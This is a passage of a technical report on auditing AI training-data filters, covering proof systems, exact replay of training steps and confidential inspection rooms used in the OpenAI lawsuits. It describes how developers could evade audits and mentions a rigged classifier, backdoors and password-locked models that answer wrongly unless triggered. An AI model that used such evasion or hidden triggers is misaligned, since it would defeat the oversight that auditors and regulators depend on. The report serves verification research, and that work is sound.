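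The developer could offer its own GPUs, but the auditor would need a reason to trust their results. Repeating a few of the runs on a trusted processor would not be enough, because a dishonest developer has to falsify only the verdicts on flagged documents, perhaps three out of 3 million, and a second sample would almost certainly miss them. The auditor needs a check that covers every run and takes little compute.

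Such checks exist for a verifier who holds both the weights and the inputs. In SafetyNets, Ghodsi and colleagues had the server prove each layer of a neural network by sumcheck, working backwards from the output. The client evaluated the final claims about weights and inputs itself, so the server didn't need a commitment. Checking the proof took the client 8 to 80 times less time than running the network would have. The two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes, and proving added less than 5% to the server's work.

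That 5% is far below today's overheads of 40 or more, but SafetyNets achieved it on networks with three or four layers, whose only operation between layers was squaring. A classifier like ModernBERT uses functions that SafetyNets can't express.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) removed this restriction by dividing the work between two processors. An untrusted GPU multiplies the matrices, and a slower trusted processor checks the products and computes everything else. In the image classifier VGG16, the steps other than matrix multiplication are only about 1.5% of the computation.

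The trusted processor can check the products with Freivalds' method, and because the weights never change, it can do most of the work in advance. It generates a secret random column s and computes Ws once for each weight matrix W. Checking a result then takes one multiplication for each number in the input and each number in the output. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that makes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The processor must keep s hidden from the GPU, which could otherwise construct wrong results that pass the check.

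In tests with image classifiers, this arrangement processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs as the trusted processor could alone. Its weakness is that the two processors must exchange a lot of data, over 50 megabytes per image with VGG16.

A text classifier has the same problem. If its 400 million weights form 400 matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, the GPU returns 400,000 numbers for every token, or 1.6 megabytes at four bytes each. A sample of 3 million documents would produce 4.8 petabytes. Transferring that at 10 gigabytes a second would take five and a half days, which is faster than four weeks, but that speed is only possible if the auditor's processor sits next to the developer's GPUs. Most auditors would do better to bring their own GPU into the developer's building.

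Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 addresses a different situation, in which a customer wants to know whether a chatbot's answer came from the advertised model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) criticises TOPLOC, a method that compares fingerprints of a model's internal values, because the verifier has to rerun the model with full access to the weights. Song makes a similar criticism of several such methods. This objection doesn't apply to an auditor who has the filter and the documents.

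Other recent systems check random parts of a single run. *FlashProve-Next*, for example, proves a few hundred randomly chosen pieces of the computation behind an answer. At its default setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Song accepts this because the usual ways of saving money change more of the computation than that. The gap is too large for a filter, since one false score lets a document through. Partial checks are also less necessary for a filter, because a full run on one document takes about two milliseconds of GPU time.

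### Scores near the threshold

The auditor may get slightly different scores from the developer, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Solberg notes that a model's results can change with the software and even with the number of texts the GPU processes together. A document that scored 0.01049 for the developer might score 0.01051 for an honest auditor, which would change the filter's decision if the threshold were 0.0105.

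Proof systems that use a whole-number version of the model also have this problem. Song points out that a provider who runs the ordinary version may be unable to prove an honest result. An auditor has more room for judgment. If a kept document scores 0.0106, the auditor can put it down to a probable rounding difference, but rounding would not explain a score of 0.6.

The developer can avoid most of these arguments by filtering a little more strictly than it claims. If it removes everything above 0.0100 and claims a threshold of 0.0105, small differences in scores no longer matter, and statement 1 still holds because it allows the developer to remove more than the filter requires. This would probably remove few extra documents. In the annealing set of O'Brien and colleagues, about 2.9% of the documents fell between the thresholds of 0.0105 and 0.5. If documents are spread evenly on a logarithmic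 scale, lowering the threshold to 0.0100 would remove another 0.04%. The auditor can check whether the margin is wide enough by scoring a few thousand documents on two types of GPU.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows that computers can also be made to give identical results, using a software library called RepOps that performs the additions in a fixed order on any GPU. RepOps increased running time by 74% to 84% for DistilBERT, a small text model of the same general type as the classifier. But it supports only 32-bit numbers, which an H100 GPU processes at about a fifteenth of its peak 16-bit speed. Running the whole filter this way could cost nearly $40,000 instead of $1,400, so it is better to use RepOps only for the few documents on which the results differ.

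Blocklists have no rounding errors, but the rule still has to be exact. O'Brien and colleagues write in one sentence that they look for documents with "two or more" blocklist terms, and in the next that documents without "more than two" need no further action. A document with exactly two terms goes to the classifier under the first wording but passes under the second. The auditor therefore needs the program itself, not just a description of it.

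### Settling a disagreement

The auditor may report a flagged document and the developer may deny it. A regulator without the staff or hardware to run the filter on the corpus can still use refereed delegation to find out who is right. In this method, two parties run the same computation, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where the two runs disagree and repeats only that step. The referee reaches the right answer as long as at least one party is honest.

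Arun and colleagues adapted the method to training. Both parties save the state of the model at regular intervals and send the referee hashes of these checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the parties repeat that stretch with more frequent checkpoints until only one training step remains. They then send hashes of every operation in that step, along with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if the inputs match, runs it itself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

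A filter is easier to referee because each document's verdict is independent of the others. Each party can put its verdicts in a hash tree. If the roots differ, the referee follows the differing branch down 30 levels to a document on which the parties' verdicts differ. It then runs the filter on that document, which takes about a second on an ordinary server processor.

A regulator could therefore hire two auditing firms to run the filter on the whole corpus, for about $2,800 in GPU time, and do almost no computing itself. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that a cryptographic proof cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation it verified. The gap is now much smaller, but a proof still costs as much as 40 runs of the filter, far more than the two runs by the auditing firms.

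The plan has a weakness peculiar to filters. An honest developer's corpus should produce "keep" every time, so a firm can report "keep" for every document without running the filter, and two firms that do this will agree perfectly. The regulator can guard against this by mixing in documents that it knows the filter would remove. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language models run by many independent operators, uses a similar method, in which operators can't tell whether a request is real work or a check.

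Refereeing also fails if both firms collude with the developer. Some schemes require more trust. *OVIG* (2026), which checks randomly chosen intervals of a training run, assumes that a majority of a committee is honest, and it doesn't keep the data private during a dispute. Each additional firm or committee member has to see the developer's documents.

### What the filter missed

Neither a re-run nor a proof shows whether the filter's verdict is correct. Ghodsi and colleagues say that SafetyNets can't catch a model's own misclassifications. An auditor who has the documents can look for such errors.

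Reading retained documents at random is a poor way to find hazardous ones that the filter missed. One person would need 150 hours to read 3,000 documents at three minutes each. If one retained document in 100,000 is hazardous, that person has only a 3% chance of seeing one.

The auditor can search more productively by reading documents where the filter is likely to fail, such as those that scored just below the threshold and those that contained only one blocklist term and so never reached the classifier. The auditor can also search for misspellings and for names that came into use after the developer wrote the blocklist.

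An auditor would also want to test the filter on unusual formats. O'Brien and colleagues note that their labelled examples came almost entirely from scientific papers, so the classifier might do worse on lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They tried to correct for this by having a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and the auditor's tests would help show whether that worked.

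A larger language model can do the first round of reading. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters could read the 3-million-document sample in about 290 GPU-hours, for about $730. O'Brien and colleagues used a model of that size to label about 75,000 documents for training and testing their filter. Human experts would then need to read only the documents the larger model flags, and the auditor can repeat the process whenever a better model appears.

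An independent reader also guards against a rigged filter. A developer that trains its own classifier could teach it to give a low hazard score to any document containing a certain phrase, then add the phrase to the papers it wants to keep. The filter would mark these papers "keep", so a proof would verify and a re-run would give the same result. A different classifier, or a person, would flag the text as hazardous. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution among the open problems in verifying AI agreements.

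The auditor can also test the filter without the corpus, by writing hazardous documents that the developer has never seen. If the filter catches 149 of them in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 98% of documents like these. The auditor learns little about how the filter handles other kinds of text, so the test's value depends on the skill of the experts who write the examples.

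Even a careful auditor learns only about the documents behind the root, which may not be the ones the developer trained on. Karamuk and colleagues leave other procedures to establish that the committed set is the right one. For a language model, this means showing that the training run used the documents behind the root.

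## Checking that the model was trained on the filtered corpus

Even if every document in the retained corpus passes the filter, the auditor still has to check statement 2, that the developer trained the model on nothing else. The obvious method is to repeat the training run. In the running example that takes 290,000 GPU-hours and costs about $725,000, compared with $1,400 for the filter. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

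Training is also harder to check by sampling than filtering is, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, while the filter is applied to each document separately. In each step, the software adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would better predict a batch of text. Text that the developer doesn't declare isn't in any list of documents, so the evidence of it is in how the weights changed.

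A developer can show an auditor a record of those changes, prove in zero knowledge that a sample of them is correct, or prove something about the finished model alone.

### The training transcript

Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor is allowed to see everything. The developer hands over a transcript containing the training documents in order, the code and settings, and the weight checkpoints saved during the run. The auditor must then check whether training on those documents produced those checkpoints.

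A dishonest developer might look for a second, harmless set of documents that leads to the same final weights. Earlier research found two ways to attempt this. The developer can choose "random" initial weights that are already close to the final ones, or craft documents that push the current weights in a chosen direction.

Choi and colleagues block both by making the documents determine the random choices in training. The developer hashes each document, then hashes all the results together with one random number. The output is the seed for the initial weights and for the order of the documents. Changing a comma in one document changes the whole order. The developer must therefore settle the documents before knowing what weights the model will have when it reaches each one, and so can't tailor a document to those weights.

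The seed also prevents a developer from starting with a model that has already been trained on hazardous text. Without it, the developer could train that model on the retained corpus exactly as declared, and every step would be correct despite the earlier training.

### Traces of the declared documents

To check the checkpoints with little compute, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts text it was just trained on slightly better than similar text it was not. A document's memorisation score is the model's average loss (how badly it predicts) on documents held out of training, minus its loss on that document. If the average is 3.2 and the document's loss is 3.0, the score is 0.2.

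They trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens over 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the score for each stretch of documents was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them, and then fell. Public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact order of the training data, showed the same pattern. It was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

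This pattern exposes several kinds of forgery. If a developer splices two runs together, the later checkpoints show no memorization of the documents before the splice. If it invents checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the expected peaks are missing. A related test looks for documents that left unusually little trace. It could distinguish complete segments from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the documents.

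The tests add about 1.3% to the compute needed for training. The auditor samples 1% of the documents and calculates the loss on each four times, and each calculation takes about a third of the compute of training on the document. In the running example, that comes to about 3,900 GPU-hours, or $10,000. This doesn't include re-running any of the training, which Choi and colleagues also need for strong guarantees. The GPT-2 run had only 18 segments, so re-running one takes 5.6% of the training compute.

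### Documents the developer did not declare

In the most important attack on a filtering claim, the developer trains on the entire retained corpus, as declared, and also on some hazardous papers. The memorisation tests can't find added documents like these, because the auditor has no copy of them to test.

Choi and colleagues simulated the use of undeclared data by adding text to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more in web text or 5% more in computer code. The memorisation test showed no difference, but the checkpoints on either side of the segment were suspiciously far apart. When the researchers re-ran the segment from the declared documents alone, they also got noticeably different weights.

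Re-running a segment works only if the auditor picks the right one. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). A developer might also hide the jump between checkpoints by secretly using a lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared their own system with these statistical tests and found that the tests could not reliably detect added data.

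### Replaying steps exactly

Rounding differences between GPUs also limit what a re-run can detect. The auditor's weights never quite match the developer's, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance, and a small addition can go undetected within it. Finding the right tolerance can take a lot of compute. *SciCheck* (2026) does a full reference training run to calibrate its tests, so for models of 300,000 parameters, verification takes 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as retraining.

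If the replay is exact, no tolerance is necessary. A single undeclared document in a batch almost always changes the resulting weights, so their hash no longer matches the one the developer recorded.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* achieves exact replay by having the developer record rounding decisions. The developer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits. When a result is close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice if its own result falls on the other side. Three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights this way for GPT-2 and for ResNet-50, an image classifier. The developer's training took 20–40% longer.

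Storage is the main obstacle. Even after compression, the log for GPT-2 takes 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a run of 10¹² tokens would need about 35 petabytes, and a model larger than GPT-2 would need more. The method also requires the auditor to repeat the entire run, and support for training across many machines was left to future work.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this for a distributed run, training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs for about a month. Anyone can replay any of the roughly 81,000 steps on a single consumer GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get a bit-for-bit identical result. The software uses RepOps, the fixed-order library of Arun and colleagues. It also computes the sequence of documents from a seed, independently of the number of machines, so the auditor knows which text belongs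 in each step. The project publishes a hash for every step and a full checkpoint for every hundredth step.

This made training take about five times as long as a well-optimised ordinary run, and closer to seven times as long with the hashing. In the running example, a fivefold cost would add $2.9 million, four times the cost of repeating the training run. That might be worthwhile for a public model that thousands of volunteers want to check on their own computers.

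An auditor with the same type of GPU as the developer needs much less, because the software only has to give repeatable results on that hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay of 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with deterministic arithmetic adding 9–11% to the time per step. A 10% increase would cost the developer in the example about $72,500.

### A blueprint for proving sampled steps

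Replay requires someone to see the documents and weights. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way for an auditor to check a large pretraining run without seeing either. It works in five stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the corpus, the initial weights and a description of the training procedure. The auditor publishes a commitment to a secret random seed.
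2. During training, the developer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and publish the hashes in a chain.
3. Network taps, devices that the auditor attaches to the cables between the developer's computers, hash the messages that pass through.
4. When the record is final, the auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and values to check.
5. The developer re-runs those parts and proves, in a zkVM, that the values match the hashes and follow from the declared procedure.

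The taps give the auditor evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent record of a computation that never took place. In a large run, the computers exchange data at every step, so the taps also reveal whether the developer ran more steps than it declared.

The zkVM receives the results of the training step from the developer's GPUs and checks a random selection instead of repeating the whole step. It uses special circuits for the 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that GPUs perform. The auditor picks 4,605 entries of each matrix product, and the zkVM recomputes each one. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. Freivalds' shortcut for checking matrix products doesn't work directly here, because the two sides of its comparison round differently even when the product is correct.

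Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2–10% overhead to training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. No one has measured the total. The largest part, 1.6–8.2% for deterministic arithmetic, is based on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The 0.5–1.5% for hashing assumes software that the team has yet to optimise. Runs that also split individual layers across GPUs would have a higher overhead until someone writes a new communication routine for them.

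The 2–10% mostly pays for keeping a record that an auditor can challenge, whereas Baker and colleagues estimated the cost of proving a whole computation. The blueprint therefore compares two different things when it describes its result as five orders of magnitude below their estimate. For a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, it budgets about $326,000 for proofs, which covers thousands of small checks but only ten complete steps. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000, which is 14 times the average cost of a step, and even that proof would check only a sample of the values.

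The design also depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Its designers know of no zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs normally use. They call producing one their highest-risk milestone and say they would have to redesign the protocol if they failed. There is also no open, formally verified tap fast enough for such a network, and no settled way to match the bytes on a cable to the values in the developer's record. The designers expect a proof of concept to take about three years.

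### What an auditor with access can leave out

The check is much simpler if the auditor is allowed to see the challenged step. The auditor loads the weights from before the step, checks that the documents in the batch belong to the retained corpus, reruns the step and compares the hash of the new weights with the one the developer recorded.

| Part of the blueprint | If the auditor may see the challenged step |
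|---|---|
| Commitments to the corpus, initial weights and procedure | Still needed |
| Deterministic arithmetic | Still needed, or an honest replay would not match |
| Hash of the weights after each step | Still needed |
| Hashes of intermediate values | Needed only for checking part of a step |
| Stored weights | Still needed |
| Network taps | Still useful for steps that nobody replays |
| zkVM and its special circuits | Replaced by running the step again |

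By the blueprint's figures, replaying a step costs about $1,000 instead of $14,000, and it checks every value. Checking every value matters for catching small additions. Suppose a developer slips one undeclared document of 1,000 tokens into a batch of 4 million tokens. A proof that samples 4,605 positions in the batch would find it only about two times in three, while an exact replay would give a different hash. Replay also needs no proof of backpropagation, so it could work much sooner.

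The auditor does have to handle the weights, which it would never see under the blueprint. The hashes of intermediate values can limit how much of the model it handles. They cover the inputs and outputs of every layer, so the auditor can ask for a single layer and check that its inputs produce its outputs. In Llama 3.1 405B, one of the 126 layers has about 3.2 billion parameters, which fit easily on one GPU. This check covers only part of a training step, but the developer doesn't know in advance which part.

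Storage limits how long the auditor can wait. One copy of the 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. To open an older step, the developer must replay the run from a saved checkpoint. This requires keeping everything else that affected training, such as the optimiser's running averages and the position in the data.

The blueprint commits the developer to its initial weights but, unlike the transcript of Choi and colleagues, leaves proof of where the weights came from to a later upgrade. An auditor should therefore insist that the developer generate them from a public seed, and should recompute them from that seed.

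### How much undeclared text could escape

Whether replaying a sample is enough depends on how much hazardous text makes a difference. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, so 300 million tokens is a reasonable amount to worry about, although a larger model may learn more from fewer tokens.

If the developer in the running example trains on batches of 4 million tokens, the run has 250,000 steps, and replaying one takes about 1.2 GPU-hours. To avoid detection, the developer would do better to concentrate the hazardous text in 75 full batches than to spread it thinly across every batch, where a single exact replay would expose it. Replaying a random 4% of the steps would cost about $29,000 and have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 75. If the hazardous text were only 1,000 papers of 10,000 tokens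 each, it would fit in three batches, and the same sample would have only a 12% chance of catching at least one.

Liu and Sharma replay 1% of the training steps. To save time on hashing, their system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the smaller result. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. The system almost always detected added data when there was enough to matter for poisoning a model. However, the simulated attacker spread the data evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random replay. In its practical version, the system also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own computer and that the developer must be unable to forge or modify. An auditor who picks the steps to replay after the record is final doesn't need that assumption.

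A developer could concentrate the text even further by stopping after step 100,000, training secretly on all 300 million tokens, and reporting the resulting weights as the outcome of step 100,001. The record would then contain one false step, which a 4% sample would have a 4% chance of finding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own protocol.

Other checks cover this case better. A step that hides weeks or even hours of extra training would probably change the weights much more than the steps around it, so an auditor can replay the steps with the largest changes as well as a random sample, as Choi and colleagues do. Network taps would record the extra traffic. The developer could do the secret training on other machines and load the weights afterwards, but it would need a connection the taps don't cover, and the unusually large change in the weights would remain.

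If the record accurately shows what text the model was trained on, the auditor can find undeclared text without replaying any training. The auditor opens random positions in the record and checks that the text there belongs to the committed corpus. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that seven openings are enough to detect, with 99% probability, that a developer used twice as much data as it declared. By the same formula, detecting an extra 300 million tokens in a run of 10¹² takes about 15,000 openings. A developer who also falsifies the record can pass this test, and only a replay would reveal the falsification.

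Any method that relies on sampling can miss very small additions to the training data. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few documents were enough to plant a backdoor. An auditor has a better chance of detecting text added to restore a whole field of knowledge that was filtered out, because restoring it probably takes more text.

The largest gap may be the training that follows pretraining. Developers now refine their models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and learns from the scores it receives. The corpus for this phase doesn't exist when the run begins, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand or derive a seed from it. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning for this reason. The blueprint leaves it as an open problem, along with models that send each token to only a few of their specialised parts. Until someone extends the methods,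 an auditor could fully verify a pretrained model and still know little about the text later used to train the version the public uses.

### Testing the finished model

zkLLMPoT, the system by Liang and colleagues, avoids the training record altogether and proves only what the finished model scored on a test. Because the auditor reveals the test text after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The auditor learns neither the weights nor anything about the corpus beyond what the score implies.

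The cost of proving a model's answers doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They report verification times of less than half a second. All these times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data and cover only the main operations. If they hold for a complete system, proving the answers to 1,000 short questions with the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 36 hours on one GPU and cost around $90. An auditor with the weights could run the same test in under a minute.

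A good score on hazardous questions would justify examining the training record more closely, but it wouldn't prove cheating, because the filter might have missed some documents or the model might have worked out the answers from harmless biology. This test can reveal the effects of undeclared text however the developer introduced it, including during reinforcement learning.

A bad score is much weaker evidence of filtering, because the developer might have trained the model on the unfiltered corpus and then taught it to refuse, or to answer wrongly unless the question contains a password. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

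The auditor can also ask for the model's loss on a particular document that the filter should have removed, since an unusually low loss may mean that the model was trained on it. But *Winter Soldier* (2025) cites earlier work in which such membership tests did little better than chance on large language models. Choi and colleagues had an easier test, because they could compare the loss at checkpoints just before and after the model was trained on a document. Much of that difference in loss fades by the end of training.

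Loss on a whole subject may be more informative. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could compare the developer's model with similar models trained with and without hazardous biology. The comparison needs careful calibration, because a model trained on a lot of ordinary biology will also predict hazardous papers fairly well.

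An auditor who can fine-tune the model has a stronger test. If a supposedly filtered model becomes proficient after a few million tokens of hazardous text, far fewer than the models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood, it probably already had the knowledge. zkLLMPoT can't fully prove the result of this test because it covers running a model but not training it, so the auditor needs either the weights or a developer who will fine-tune the model under supervision.

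## How inspection is kept confidential without zero knowledge

Re-running a filter or replaying training steps takes little computing, but the developer must let an auditor see the documents and, for training, the weights. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) describe an "intractable conflict" between the transparency that regulators demand and the secrecy that companies need, and propose zero-knowledge proofs to resolve it. In *ZKAP*, the lawyer Radoslavov proposes using such proofs under the EU AI Act and argues that direct inspection would conflict with European trade-secret and data-protection law. Radoslavov has filed patents on the scheme but has no working prototype.

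Confidential inspection already happens. Bank examiners have done it for generations, and lawyers suing OpenAI have searched its training data since 2024. Their experience suggests that keeping the data secret is often easier than getting useful access to it.

### What the law allows

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission two main ways to examine a general-purpose model. The first, under Article 91, is to request the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Annex XI requires this documentation to include where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it, so the Commission can already demand a written account of a filter.

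If the written information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention training data, so to run a filter over a corpus, the Commission would probably have to rely on Article 91 and show that it needs the documents to assess a particular obligation. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 74 explicitly gives national authorities full access to the training data where their work requires it.

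Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these powers over general-purpose models. A developer that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep information confidential, including trade secrets, request only the data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion makes it harder to revisit an audit, but the auditor can keep the corpus's Merkle root, the filter's hash and the result, which take up almost no space and reveal very little.

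These rules answer much of Radoslavov's objection. The EU's trade-secrets directive does not override other laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. Data-protection law also permits legally required disclosures, but it favours asking for as little personal data as possible, so a sample of 3,000 documents is easier to justify than a copy of a billion.

A voluntary audit has less legal support. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that contracts can also prevent developers from disclosing training data, and a publisher that licensed its archive to a developer may not have agreed to let an auditor read it. The developer would have to put audit rights into its licences from the start.

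US federal law gives no comparable power to inspect frontier models. One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The article reported that the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for evaluators inside AI companies. For now, the best American evidence about inspecting a training corpus comes from the courts.

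### The room at OpenAI

Authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates sued OpenAI for training on their books. In September 2024, according to Futurism, the two sides agreed that the authors' representatives could view OpenAI's training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access. It was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see the data.

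The New York Times and other newspapers, which had brought similar suits in New York, negotiated their own terms. A judge approved them on October 4, 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024). The room works as follows:

- OpenAI provides a laptop that can reach a host computer holding the training data but no unauthorised machines. A file on the laptop describes how the data is organised.
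- Inspectors give five days' notice and work from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days. With notice, their programs can run around the clock for several days.
- They can ask for extra software a week ahead. OpenAI has to approve it, but may not withhold approval unreasonably.
- Phones, cameras and storage devices stay outside. OpenAI's staff may watch through a window or from elsewhere outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
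- Everyone who enters signs a confidentiality agreement, shows photo identification and signs a log. OpenAI receives their names five business days before their first visit.

The rules on taking information out are the most useful for a filter audit. Inspectors may not copy training data into their notes, but they may record statistics, such as the number of hits or a match score, and the files they came from. They can copy these notes onto a storage device under supervision at the end of the day. To take out a passage, they save it in a special folder along with its exact location. OpenAI then has seven business days to hand it over or object. If the two sides cannot agree, the court decides.

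An auditor could therefore leave the room with the filter's verdict on every sampled document but without any of the text. The auditor would need a formal request only for documents that the filter flagged.

Other developers have accepted similar terms. In March 2025, the New York court approved a nearly identical protocol for Microsoft in another *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), this time covering post-training data. In a suit by book authors, Anthropic agreed in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) to provide a secure room and an offline computer.

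Courts can also order a developer to hand over data. Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes how a California judge ordered OpenAI in January 2025 to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had offered only the documents of at least 20,000 words, which the authors said would miss some of the copying. The judge kept the dataset's size and technical details secret and had the parties file a security plan under seal. In a separate suit against Meta, a judge granted access to fine-tuning datasets but found that producing the raw data would be too burdensome because of its size. An auditor checking a filter can avoid that problem by asking only for the retained corpus.

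### What went wrong in the room

According to the newspapers, access was much worse in practice than on paper. In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, News Plaintiffs (2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week alone. They allege that OpenAI refused to install some software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches in progress. Their lawyers and experts had to make repeated trips across the country to use the machines.

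OpenAI had given the newspapers two virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software) for their searches. The worst loss came on November 14, 2024, when OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and results stored on one of them. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit* (2024), the newspapers' experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, it did little to show where the articles had been.

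MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reports that the newspapers' lawyers told the judge they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested to the machine, according to Yadav (2024) in *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*.

The loss affected the inspectors' work, not the training data. An auditor can prevent such a loss by taking a copy of its notes and verdicts out of the room every evening, which the protocol allows, and by keeping its own copy of the filter program. Owning the computer, or at least being the only party with an administrator's password, also helps.

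The newspapers later came to believe that much of the work had been unnecessary. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the training data efficiently. The newspapers now allege that OpenAI had already run such searches for their articles, and that they learned the full extent of its abilities only in April 2026, when a company witness testified for a second time. OpenAI disputes this. In MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), the company defends the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it spent providing evidence, and calls the sanctions motion an attempt to avoid proving the case.

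Whoever is right, the dispute shows how much an inspector depends on what the developer discloses about its own systems. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen's "defeat device", software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's behaviour. A search tool could likewise leave out certain files when inspectors use it. The New York protocol does not require OpenAI to commit to its data, so an inspector can't be sure that the files stay the same from one day to the next.

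A filter audit should cause fewer arguments than the newspapers' search did, because the auditor brings one program that both sides have already examined and expects one answer for each document. The newspapers were looking for millions of articles in an unfamiliar corpus and had to experiment with different searches.

Even so, disputes over an inspection could cost more than computing a proof. News Plaintiffs say they spent hundreds of hours of lawyers' and experts' time on disputes that OpenAI could have avoided. At an assumed $500 an hour, 250 hours would cost $125,000, about as much as a zero-knowledge proof of the filter in the running example at the overhead Song reports. Some of those hours went into disputes about chatbot logs, and opponents in a lawsuit have more reason to argue than a developer and an auditor it hired. But a developer that expects a hostile inspection could reasonably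 prefer to pay for the proof.

### Inspectors who work inside banks

Bank examination works better partly because a regulator sets the terms. Examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) have legal authority to look into all of a national bank's affairs, and some work at the largest banks full-time. They read loan files and internal risk reports that would be valuable to competitors. A bank that obstructed them would risk its licence, so it has less reason to fight over access than a company defending a lawsuit.

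Several laws make banks more willing to cooperate. Examination reports are exempt from public-records requests. A bank that shows its regulator confidential legal advice can still withhold that advice from everyone else. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses trade secrets can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be removed from the job. Senior examiners who leave the government must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they recently supervised.

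An AI regulator could copy all of these rules, but it would find it harder to recruit similar inspectors, because few people can examine a training run and don't want to work for the companies that train the models.

### A machine that releases only a verdict

Much of the risk in an inspection comes from people reading documents, which a filter audit mostly doesn't require. The developer could put a sealed computer in its own building and connect it to nothing except a drive holding the retained corpus. The computer hashes every document, recomputes the root, runs the filter, and displays the root and the number of documents the filter would remove. Afterwards, the developer destroys the computer's storage.

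One server with eight GPUs could check the whole corpus in the running example in about half a day if it ran a blocklist first, or in about three days without one.

The developer must make sure the program can't leak text through its answer. A count between zero and a billion carries 30 bits, so a malicious program could encode about four characters of a document in it. Over 1,000 runs, it could leak nearly 4 kilobytes, or one whole document. Reading the program's source code and limiting the number of runs should reduce this risk to almost nothing. If the count isn't zero, the auditor can ask to see the flagged documents in an inspection room.

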